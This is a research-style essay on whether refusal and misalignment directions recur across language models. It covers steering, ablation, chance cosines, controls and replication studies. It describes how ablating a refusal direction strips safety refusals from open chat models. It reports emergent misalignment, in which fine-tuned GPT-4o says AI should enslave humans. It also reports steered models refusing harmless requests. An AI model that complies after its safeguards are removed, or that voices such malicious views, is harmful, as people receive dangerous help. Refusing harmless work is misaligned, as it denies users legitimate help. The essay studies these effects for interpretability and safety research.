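# Recurring refusal and misalignment directions in language models: shared mechanism or shared linear readout

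## Directions in a model's activations and what their recurrence could mean

A refusal direction is a line through a chat model's internal activations along which researchers can switch the model's refusal of harmful requests on or off. A misalignment direction separates misaligned, broadly harmful answers from aligned ones, and pushing a model along it makes misaligned answers more or less frequent. Since 2024 researchers have reported such directions in many models from different developers, often using the same simple method. The directions may recur because the models compute the behaviour in the same way, or each model may compute it in its own way, with an outcome that happens to lie along a line researchers can find and push on. Engineers can refit a monitor to each new model in either case, but an explanation of how one model comes to refuse, or to turn malicious, applies to another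 only if they share the mechanism.

### The residual stream and chat fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, a list of some thousands of numbers (5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba), and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for token i as

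x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

and leave out details such as normalisation. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per word of the vocabulary, the logit, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token. Every component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so the stream is where one component can leave information for a later one. A common hypothesis holds that models represent concepts there as directions, that is, as unit vectors along which an activation can have a larger or smaller component.

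Developers train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on dialogues so that it follows instructions, and on further examples or preference judgements so that it declines harmful ones. A chat template wraps each message in marker tokens. The markers after the user's request are the same for every request, so any difference in activations at those positions between harmful and harmless requests must have come from earlier tokens through attention. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at those positions and found a single direction that controls refusal in each of thirteen open chat models.

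### Emergent misalignment

Misalignment directions come from a different experiment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained code with a security vulnerability and no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on the validation set. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and again for coherence, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment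 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the same group's pre-registered set of 48 questions gave 6%.

This broad harmful behaviour after a narrow fine-tune, on questions unrelated to the training data, is called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals can occur separately. In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. Most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. They infer that the misalignment depends on the intent that the training data imply on the assistant's side, rather than on the code itself.

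Later work produced the effect with other training data and in other models. Betley and colleagues got it from number sequences that a model had generated under an instruction to be evil, even though they deleted the instruction before training. They also got it in a base model without chat training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got it from bad advice in many fields and in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. They traced it to features in the activations that correspond to misaligned characters. Betley and colleagues regard such findings as support for a hypothesis that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so strengthening one kind through a narrow task also strengthens the others.

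Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models between 8 and 671 billion parameters showed it consistently across random seeds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that when misalignment seemed to vanish after a few good examples, this was largely because answer lengths differed between the datasets. The educational control does not replicate everywhere either. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%, so the ordering was, if anything, reversed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the whole effect as data-dependent generalisation that can be predicted from the base model's representations. This variation complicates the question of recurrence, because studies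 that compare misaligned models select those in which fine-tuning produced misalignment, and a direction that all of them share may partly reflect that selection.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The usual estimate is the difference-in-means. One takes a set of texts of one kind and a contrasting set, records the residual stream at a fixed layer and token position, averages within each set and subtracts:

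r = μ₊ − μ₋, and r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Here μ₊ is the mean activation on the first set, μ₋ is the mean on the second, ‖r‖ is the length of r, and r̂ is the direction. For refusal, the two sets are harmful and harmless requests. For misalignment, they are usually misaligned and aligned answers.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x′ = x + α r̂

Ablation removes the component of the activation that lies along it:

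x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the harmful activation (5, 5) and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for the harmless activation (2, 1).

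Steering the harmless activation with α = 5 gives (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5), which is the harmful activation, so later layers will respond as they do to a harmful request. Ablating the harmful activation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and ablating the harmless one gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Because the results are identical, later layers cannot treat them differently. The other pair, (3, 5) and (0, 1), also merges, at (−0.48, 0.36). Only the variation at right angles to r̂ remains, and in this example it is unrelated to harm.

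In a real model, harmful and harmless requests differ along many directions at once. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on this direction, and steering tests whether moving the activations along it is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation sets the component along this direction to zero, but the harmless mean in the example has a component of 1.4, so ablation does not exactly restore the harmless state and also shifts harmless activations.

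### Shared mechanism and shared linear readout

Two chat models could both refuse dangerous requests but compute the refusal differently. In one, a few attention heads respond to dangerous nouns and write along a direction in the residual stream. In the other, the middle layers estimate what the user intends, and different components write the result along a direction. In each model, refusal tracks the activation along that model's direction, and steering and ablation both work. The models have a shared linear readout, meaning that the outcome can be read and steered along a direction in each, whatever computation produces it. They do not have a shared mechanism, which would require both to reach the behaviour from the same kind of input through corresponding components and steps. Steering would not distinguish the two models, but a request with a dangerous word and an innocent purpose would.

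One reason to expect a linear readout in nearly any model is that the last step from residual stream to logits is a matrix multiplication, apart from normalisation. Refusals begin with a handful of stock openings, so the model's preference for an opening that refuses over one that complies is close to a dot product between the final activation and a fixed vector. Some direction near the output must therefore control refusal, whatever computation came before it. More generally, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that for tasks with two fixed answers, the direction to which the output responds just before the last step is almost the same for every input. Finding a direction in the middle layers is less trivial, but linearity alone is still weak evidence about the mechanism.

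It helps to arrange the possible claims as a ladder, from weak to strong.

1. Recipe: the same procedure finds a working direction in each model.
2. Correspondence: a map between two models' activation spaces, fitted without using the behaviour, carries one model's direction onto the other's.
3. Mechanism: the same kinds of input, acting through corresponding components, produce the value along the direction in each model.

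The correspondence claim needs a map because separately trained models have unrelated axes, and often different numbers of them. A cosine between a direction in Llama (Meta's models) and one in Qwen is meaningless until a map translates one into the other's coordinates. Two fine-tunes of the same base model start from the same weights and keep nearly the same coordinates, so researchers compare their directions directly. But sharing a base model also makes agreement between them less surprising, and that agreement provides little evidence about models that don't share one.

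### Why the recipe claim is weak evidence

The average activations of two different sets of texts are never exactly equal, even if a coin flip sorted the texts, so a difference-in-means vector always exists. This doesn't show that the individual pairs agree, because a few pairs with large differences can determine the mean while the rest point in other directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference, and uses the average of these cosines to gauge whether the pairs share a direction.

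Separating the two groups with a plane proves little more. A plane in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d components of its normal vector and an offset. Requiring the corresponding linear function to take a prescribed value at each of n points gives n equations in those numbers. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations have a solution for any assignment of labels. Arditi and colleagues estimated their directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. In a model of width 5,120, some plane separates 256 such points perfectly even if the labels are random.

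Testing on fresh examples removes this artefact but leaves a subtler one, in which a probe decodes information about a property that the network has not computed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, demonstrates this with an untrained, randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. A simple probe on the network's activations for 300 film-review sentences classified sentiment above chance on held-out sentences, presumably because different words stay distinguishable after any random mixing. The paper also notes that large networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, so incompatible explanations can all pass the same causal intervention test.

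Successful steering is stronger evidence than separability, since random labels will not generally yield a vector that controls refusal, but it still does not single out the direction the model uses. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied a direction in Qwen3-14B meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistakes. It compared this direction with 960 others, each scaled to disturb the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the original produced 73% of its effect. This result covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, but if the pattern is typical, a wide range of directions around the original would pass a steering test.

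### How large a cosine chance produces

Researchers mostly compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. If one unit vector is fixed and another is drawn at random in d dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the fixed vector is the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/d. The typical size of a chance cosine is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small and 0.014 in 5,120 dimensions. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 for random directions in Qwen3-14B. For random subspaces, the quantity corresponding to 1/d is the rank divided by the width, so Nadaf's expected overlap for random four-dimensional subspaces is 4/5,120, or 0.0008.

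Real activations do not spread evenly over the available dimensions, so a baseline that assumes they do is the wrong one, and it makes almost any reported cosine look enormous. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. Taking a difference of means cancels any offset that both groups share, so the 0.75 figure overstates how similar refusal directions would be by chance, but the uneven spread around the offset remains.

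Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measures how evenly variance is spread across the activations' principal axes with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along those axes. The ratio equals d when the variance is even and falls towards 1 when a few axes account for most of it. For random vectors with the same variances as the activations, the typical cosine is roughly 1 over the square root of this ratio, instead of 1/√d. At the marker tokens where a chat model's refusal or compliance is determined, Reblitz-Richardson measured ratios between about 9 and 15 in four models. A typical chance cosine there is around 0.3, about twenty times 1/√d. In the same paper's comparison of a refusal direction with a moral-judgement direction at that position, the 95th percentile of chance cosines was 0.41 in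 OLMo-3 (from the Allen Institute for AI), 0.42 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B. Nadaf, comparing separately fine-tuned copies of one model at width 5,120, put the empirical chance level at 0.11. The cosine of 0.90 reported in that comparison is above all these chance levels, but a cosine of 0.2 or 0.3 between two refusal directions may not exceed chance.

Noise in the estimates also limits how high the cosine between two directions can be. Two estimates of the same direction from different halves of the data do not agree perfectly, and two different directions can hardly be expected to agree better. In the cross-modal study, most directions had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91, but some image directions had only 0.45 to 0.84. A cosine of 0.4 between two directions as noisy as the worst of these would be close to full agreement.

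### Controls

The simplest control repeats an intervention with a random direction of equal length, sometimes chosen to be perpendicular to the direction under test. If the random direction works as well, the behaviour responds to disturbance in general. Reblitz-Richardson reports a result that failed this control. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction had appeared to flip 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. In a rerun with twenty random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction flipped none, while the random ones flipped up to 61% at the smaller of two strengths and 83% at the larger. The random pushes had overwhelmed the model's preferences, which were already weak.

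However, two vectors of the same length can disturb a model's output to very different degrees, because the output is far more sensitive to movement along some directions than others. Luo and colleagues instead matched directions by the KL divergence they cause on unrelated prompts, a measure of how far the output probabilities move. Even then, random directions produced on average 26.5% of the real direction's effect, and that part of a steering result is not specific to the concept. They also tried a seemingly stricter control, rebuilding the direction from the same pairs of texts after randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as positive. A quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the four out of 320 that had a larger effect than the original all had cosines above 0.8. When shuffling the labels leaves much of the original direction in place,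 this control partly compares the direction with itself.

A suitable control for cosines and projections is a covariance-matched null, which tests whether the observed cosine exceeds those produced by random vectors with the same variances and correlations as real activations. This control can fail unnoticed when one or two dimensions carry enormous values, as happens in some models. A single dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, so nearly every random vector points along it. Reblitz-Richardson found that the 95th percentile of chance cosines rose to 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, too high for any finding to exceed, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. Rescaling each dimension by its own standard deviation mostly fixes this, and researchers can check the fix with a positive control, a measurement whose answer is already known. If the positive control also falls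 below chance, a low value for the direction of interest is uninformative. This happened at the decision token of OLMo-3, where directions for moral content projected onto their own common subspace at 0.40 to 0.47, below a chance level of 0.56.

Testing a direction on held-out categories guards against the possibility that it only tracks the topic of the examples. A refusal direction estimated from requests about weapons and fraud should also control refusals on other topics, such as self-harm, and a misalignment direction taken from a model trained on bad medical advice should also work on one trained on insecure code. New examples from the same categories are a much weaker test. Directions do not always transfer. When Luo and colleagues applied their procedure to a new collection of factual claims, the direction raised the preference score in only one of three models and did not reliably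 improve the accuracy of the answers in any of them.

Swapping activations between matched inputs goes furthest towards the mechanism claim. The researcher writes two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the model on both, and copies the activation at a chosen place from one run into the other. If the output changes accordingly, that place carries the difference, and by moving the place one can trace where the difference enters and which parts pass it on. Copying only the component along a unit vector v from input A into input B gives

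x′ = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

A swap inserts activation values that the model actually produces, whereas steering can add a vector of any size. But swaps can also give misleading results. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson got erratic changes in refusal because the model already refused the test requests 83 to 100% of the time, which left little room for the rate to rise. An apparent difference between Llama and OLMo-3 at layer 16 also mostly disappeared when the swap was made at layer 12. Llama's computation of whether to refuse was complete before layer 16, so a swap there came too late to change it. Comparisons between models therefore have to match stages of computation, not just layer numbers.

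### Pathways the model does not normally use

Even with many of these controls, an intervention along a direction can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it on a network with three hidden units. The input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is zero for every input.

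The direction halfway between the first two units is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Swapping along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap looks like a perfect success, although neither of the two units normally contributes to the output. It works because it transfers variation from the disconnected unit to the idle one, which affects the output when it is active. Ablation is also misleading here. With x = 5, removing the same direction changes (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output drops to 0, which would suggest that the network depends on that direction.

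Makelov and colleagues also found the pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and require the model to work out which one receives something. They trained a direction inside one MLP layer to carry the order of the names. Swapping along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. The figure fell to 13.5% when they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, and swapping the whole layer slightly increased the preference (−8%). For a direction in the residual stream, the figures were much closer together, at 140.7% for the full direction, 127.5% without the part that the relevant attention heads cannot pick up, and 123.6% for the whole state. Makelov and colleagues expect the residual stream, where refusal and misalignment directions are mostly found, to be less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers have computed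 for a token must pass through it and cannot bypass the intervention.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose method found the MLP direction, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the input to the output, fails the same test. When the part that the output weights cancel is removed, a swap from input 5 into input 1 yields 1.8 instead of 5. They consider such directions facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They also call the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the swap changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases. The objection to the test is correct, and Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the axes of the toy network exchanges the roles of the faithful and the illusory direction. The objection is weaker against the comparison with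 the whole layer. If replacing everything in a layer has no effect and replacing one component has a large one, the layer does not contribute that effect in normal operation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turned that comparison into a general rule. The effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. In a small Qwen model on film reviews, a direction trained to maximise its effect moved the output three times as far as swapping the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of swapping the whole input, rather than to maximise its own effect, removed most of the excess. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 shows such an excess, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

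Difference-in-means directions are less likely to include an idle direction, because researchers don't train them on the effect of the intervention. Subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's removes whatever the two means share, including any idle direction. In the toy network, the means for x = 5 and x = 1 differ by (4, 0, 4), so the difference on the idle unit is zero. This protection applies only at the layer and position where the direction was estimated. Researchers also commonly compute many candidate directions and keep the one that works best, which reintroduces selection by effect. They often apply a direction from one position to every token, or steer with multiples well beyond what the model produces by itself. A direction that carries the refusal decision at one token may be idle at another, and pushing along it there tests a computation that the model does not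 ordinarily perform.

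## One refusal direction in each of thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of thirteen chat models, which have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and belong to five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Qwen and Yi learned to refuse through fine-tuning on examples, while Gemma and the Llama models learned through training on preference judgements. The result holds in both groups, so it is not specific to one of these training methods.

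### How the study picks one vector

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from existing collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer and every marker token after the request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. They then used another 32 requests of each kind to choose one candidate per model.

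Generating full answers for every candidate would take too long, so they scored only the first token of the reply. Each family begins its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as "I" for "I cannot" or "As" for "As an AI". If p is the total probability of those tokens, the refusal metric is the log-odds

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not. A value of −4.6 corresponds to a probability of 1%.

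The rule picks the candidate vector whose ablation gives the lowest average m on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector must raise the average m above zero on harmless requests, ablating it must change the output on harmless requests by a KL divergence of less than 0.1, and the vector must come from the first 80% of the layers.

The last condition matters most for interpretation because it excludes directions close to the output, which could work simply by blocking the word "I". In Llama-3 8B, the chosen direction appears to do more than this, because the model with that direction ablated still wrote a standard refusal sentence when the user asked for that exact sentence.

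The first-token metric is crude because a willing answer can also start with "I" and a refusal can start with other words, as *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) points out. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on full replies.

### Removing and adding the direction

In the removal test, they ablated the direction at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. In the addition test, they added the vector at its original length, only at the layer it came from, while the model responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. None of these prompts had been used to find or choose the direction.

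A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, separately classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Without intervention, Llama-3 8B refused 95% of the harmful requests, and 97% of its replies were classified as safe. With the direction ablated, it refused 1%, and 15% of its replies were classified as safe, so at least 14% were safe without being refusals. Llama-3 70B, for example, was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round. Phrase matching can also count too many refusals, as when Qwen 72B opened one reply with a stock refusal and then complied.

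Ablation hardly affected Llama-3 8B's prediction of ordinary text. Its average loss on the Pile, a large text collection, rose from 2.348 to 2.362. The paper also shows that a fixed change to the weights is equivalent to the ablation.

Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests and give reasons for refusing. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

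The scores from the selection stage cover all thirteen models. Token −1 is the last token before the reply, and token −5 is the fifth from last.

| Model | Layer | Share of depth | Token | m on harmful requests, direction ablated | m on harmless requests, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% | −1 | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% | −1 | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% | −1 | −5.1 | 1.6 |
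| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | −1 | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | −5 | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% | −1 | −11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | −2 | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | −1 | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | −1 | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | −1 | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | −1 | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | −5 | −9.7 | 7.7 |
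| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | −5 | −7.8 | 0.1 |

Removing the direction suppresses refusal in all thirteen models. Even the weakest score, −4.2 in Qwen 72B, corresponds to a refusal opening in little more than 1% of cases. Adding the direction has much less consistent effects. The two Llama-3 models have the same refusal tokens, yet the added vector makes a refusal opening almost certain in the 8B model and only about 53% likely in the 70B model.

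### What "single" means

Each of the thirteen models has its own refusal direction, although the paper's title could suggest that they share one. Arditi and colleagues computed no cosines between models and fitted no map between their activation spaces. Their procedure worked on all thirteen models, which supports the recipe claim, the weakest on the ladder. This is still a substantial result, because most vectors do not control refusal. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) added random directions of equal strength to newer models and found that these had at most 1% of the effect of the model's own refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues offer little evidence for the mechanism claim. Their only analysis of components covers Qwen 1.8B and one nonsense suffix that suppresses the refusal direction in that model.

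Within each model, removing one dimension out of thousands suppresses most refusals. This does not show that the model has only one refusal direction, because the method takes the difference between two means, which is always one vector. Other directions may also control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. The selection rule also chooses a vector by its effect on refusal, so a large effect is poor evidence that the model itself uses that vector.

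The method also ablates the same vector at every layer. Armstrong and colleagues compared this with ablating a separately estimated direction at each layer. Their models still refused 19% of harmful requests on average with the single direction ablated, but only 8 to 9% with layer-specific directions ablated. A single vector is therefore a good approximation to a direction that changes with depth.

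It is less clear what the direction represents. The models refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so the two means differ both in how dangerous the request is and in what the model is about to do. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger. Siu and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate the danger of the request from the model's refusal. They gave each model a standing instruction to refuse everything, so that harmful and harmless requests got the same reply, and estimated the direction from those activations. They then removed the instruction and tested the direction.

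Adding the direction estimated with the blanket instruction still made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 95% of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-72B, it produced a refusal rate of 1%, compared with 63% for a direction estimated without the instruction at the same layer and token. The recipe may therefore capture an estimate of harm in one model and something closer to the decision to refuse in another. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the blanket instruction may also have changed how the Qwen model processed the requests. But it shows how two models can both pass the original tests even though their directions represent different things.

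Although base models do not refuse, Arditi and colleagues found that in four of them, activations had a high cosine similarity with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction on harmful requests and a low one on harmless requests. They infer that safety training repurposes an existing representation. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) estimated a direction within the base version of OLMo-3 and found that its cosine similarity with the chat version's direction was 0.155, against a chance level of 0.07. The two findings are compatible if a base model separates harmful from harmless requests mostly along other directions and only slightly along the one that later controls refusal. If so, "repurposes" is too strong, at least for OLMo-3.

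### Where the direction sits

The chosen layer ranges from 26% of the model's depth in Llama-2 70B to 78% in Qwen 72B, just under the selection rule's limit of 80%. Among the three Llama-2 models, it ranges from 26% to 65%. Nine of the thirteen vectors come from the last token, but this token differs between chat templates. In Qwen it is a line break after the word "assistant", and in Llama-2 it is the end of a tag that closes the instruction. The two Yi models share a template, but their vectors come from different token positions.

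Some of this scatter comes from the rule, which selects only the best candidate even if others are nearly as good. Siu and colleagues devised another rule that compares activations instead of output words. For Llama-3 8B, it chose the last token at layer 11, while the original rule chose the fifth-from-last token at layer 12. Both directions steer the model, so the exact location is weak evidence of where the model computes refusal.

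However, some of the differences between families are real. Siu and colleagues reran the original rule and got the same layer and token as before in Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B. The selected layer and token were also the same in the newer Llama-3.1-70B as in Llama-3 70B, and the selection in Llama-3.1-8B was one layer away from that in Llama-3 8B. Armstrong and colleagues tested directions at three depths in each of their models, with five strengths at each depth. A quarter of the way through, the best strength made Llama-3.1-8B refuse every harmless request, while Qwen2.5-7B refused none. Three quarters of the way through, Llama refused 6% and Qwen refused 100%. Halfway through, the direction worked fully in both models.

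Refusal thus seems to be determined earlier in Llama models than in Qwen models. This difference doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, but the locations provide no evidence for one.

### Later models

The most systematic replication is by Armstrong and colleagues, who tested eleven newer models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fixed the layer in advance at half the model's depth, which avoids most of the bias from choosing settings by how large an effect they produce. At the best of five strengths, the direction made eight of the models refuse 88 to 100% of harmless requests. It had no effect on Qwen2.5-72B at that depth at any strength, but the model refused every request when they intervened at three quarters of its depth instead. Llama-3.2-1B refused only 50% of harmless requests, and Mistral-7B 20%.

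The length of the added vector needed to make a model refuse half of the harmless requests varied widely. Gemma-2-27B needed a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation. Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest models needed one 80% as long, which is a large disturbance. This may explain why Siu and colleagues, who added the vector at its original length, found that removing it readily stopped Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B from refusing harmful requests, but adding it was less effective at making them refuse harmless ones. Llama-3 70B had shown the same imbalance in the original study.

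Gemma-2-27B is the clearest exception. In Siu and colleagues' rerun, the original rule did not converge on a direction for it, and they found that its average activations on harmful and harmless requests were almost parallel. Armstrong and colleagues could induce refusal in it, but ablating the direction made every reply repetitive, so the test could not isolate the effect on refusal. For Phi-3-mini, the result depended heavily on how they computed the direction. After they ablated a direction computed from raw activations, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. When they scaled every activation to the same length before computing the direction, it refused 81%.

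Mistral-7B failed for a different reason. It refuses only 9% of harmful requests to begin with, so the contrast between harmful and harmless requests contains little refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original procedure on Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models, with requests translated into 13 languages. A direction estimated from English requests also suppressed refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. "Universal" here means across languages within one model, since each model again has its own vector. The result shows that the direction does not depend on English wording, but it cannot show whether the model reacts to dangerous words or to the user's purpose, because a translation preserves both.

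*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended this to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages in which the model refuses at least some of the time transferred broadly, but those from languages in which it rarely refuses did not reliably change refusal in any language. The method therefore seems to need some refusals, though perhaps not many. In models with deliberately weakened safety training, Siu and colleagues still found directions that lowered the rate of harmful answers by 10 to 20%.

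Two further replications are weaker evidence than their results suggest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in small Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models that raised the share of refusal openings to 100% in Qwen3 and Gemma. But the direction lies late in the network, and multiplying it by the final output matrix yields the opening words. The original study's layer limit was meant to exclude this kind of direction. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that ablation reduced refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgement almost unchanged (0.73 against 0.75), but the model refused so few requests at the start that ablation had little to remove.

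All these results come from open models of at most 72 billion parameters, most of which answer without reasoning at length first. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which does reason first, the written reasoning can change whether the model refuses.

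## Whether refusal is one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues found one refusal direction in each model they studied, and other researchers have since looked for more. If many directions in a model control refusal, the directions found in two different models may not correspond to each other, so their recurrence across models would be weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Concept cones

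In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of computing them from averages. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it to improve a score. The score improves when removing the vector makes the model answer harmful requests, when adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and when removing it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged.

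They then searched for whole regions in which every direction has these effects. Such a region, which they call a concept cone, contains all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

of n perpendicular unit vectors b. The λ cannot be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would push against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all their models, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They checked each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the samples failed to control refusal, and in the Qwen family this happened sooner in the smaller models. A possible reason is that the 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 dimensions in its residual stream and the smallest has only 1,536, which leaves less room for separate directions.

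A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because perpendicular vectors can all have a positive component along one underlying direction. Let u be the direction through the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Each of the five b vectors has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with u. Adding enough of any of them moves the activation along u, so all five would pass a steering test even if later layers responded only to u. Removal is a harder test because, if the refusal signal lies entirely along u, removing one b vector reduces the signal along u by only a fifth. Removing single vectors from the cone did suppress refusal, so the simplest one-direction account is wrong, unless later layers respond to u only above a threshold and losing a fifth of the signal takes it below that threshold.

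Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation x leaves the component along r unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x

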